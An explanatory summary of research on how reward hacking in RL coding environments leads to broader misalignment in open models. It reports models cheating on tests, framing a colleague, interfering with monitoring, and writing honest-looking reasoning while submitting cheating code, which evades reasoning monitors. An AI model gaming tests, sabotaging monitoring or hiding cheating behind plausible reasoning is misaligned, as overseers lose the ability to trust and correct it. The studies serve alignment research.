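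Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, can affect behaviour well beyond the training task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on programming problems with tests that a model could pass without solving the problem.

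In one version, the prompt described the available cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat at most settings of the KL penalty. Most also misbehaved more often in two tests unrelated to programming, one of whether the model would frame a colleague and one of whether it would interfere with monitoring. Olmo 32B, trained without a KL penalty, framed the colleague in 27% of trials. But its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was only 6.4%, and the effect varied greatly between models.

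In a second version, the models learned about the cheats from about 70,000 synthetic documents before RL, and the prompts did not mention the cheats. Two runs of Olmo 7B then framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. RL did not cause all the misbehaviour in this version. The documents alone increased it in two of the four models, and Olmo 7B also became slightly worse after the same RL with the cheats disabled.

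The KL penalty did not reliably prevent any of this. Olmo 32B learned to cheat faster with a lower KL coefficient, and Golechha and colleagues expected somewhat more misbehaviour without a penalty. But Olmo 7B's average rate of misbehaviour was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with a coefficient of 0.02.

With the higher penalty coefficient, the models' written reasoning more often set out an honest solution even though the submitted code cheated. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the penalty caused this, but they compared only a few runs and make no firm claim. The reason may be that the penalty applies to every token, while the reward for passing the tests depends only on the code. The penalty could then keep the reasoning close to its original, honest-looking style without stopping the cheating. If so, the cheating would be harder to detect by monitoring the reasoning.

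Reward hacking does not always spread in this way. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a more varied set of coding environments, without a KL penalty or any documents about cheating. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar environments. But they showed almost no misbehaviour on the tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi interfered with monitoring in some cases, as it had before training.

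The same two models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code, so they were not immune. The SFT and RL runs used different training data, however, so on-policy sampling may not explain the difference. Yudelson and Ivanov add that their RL may have been too weak, and that they can't rule out a different result from a longer or better-tuned run.
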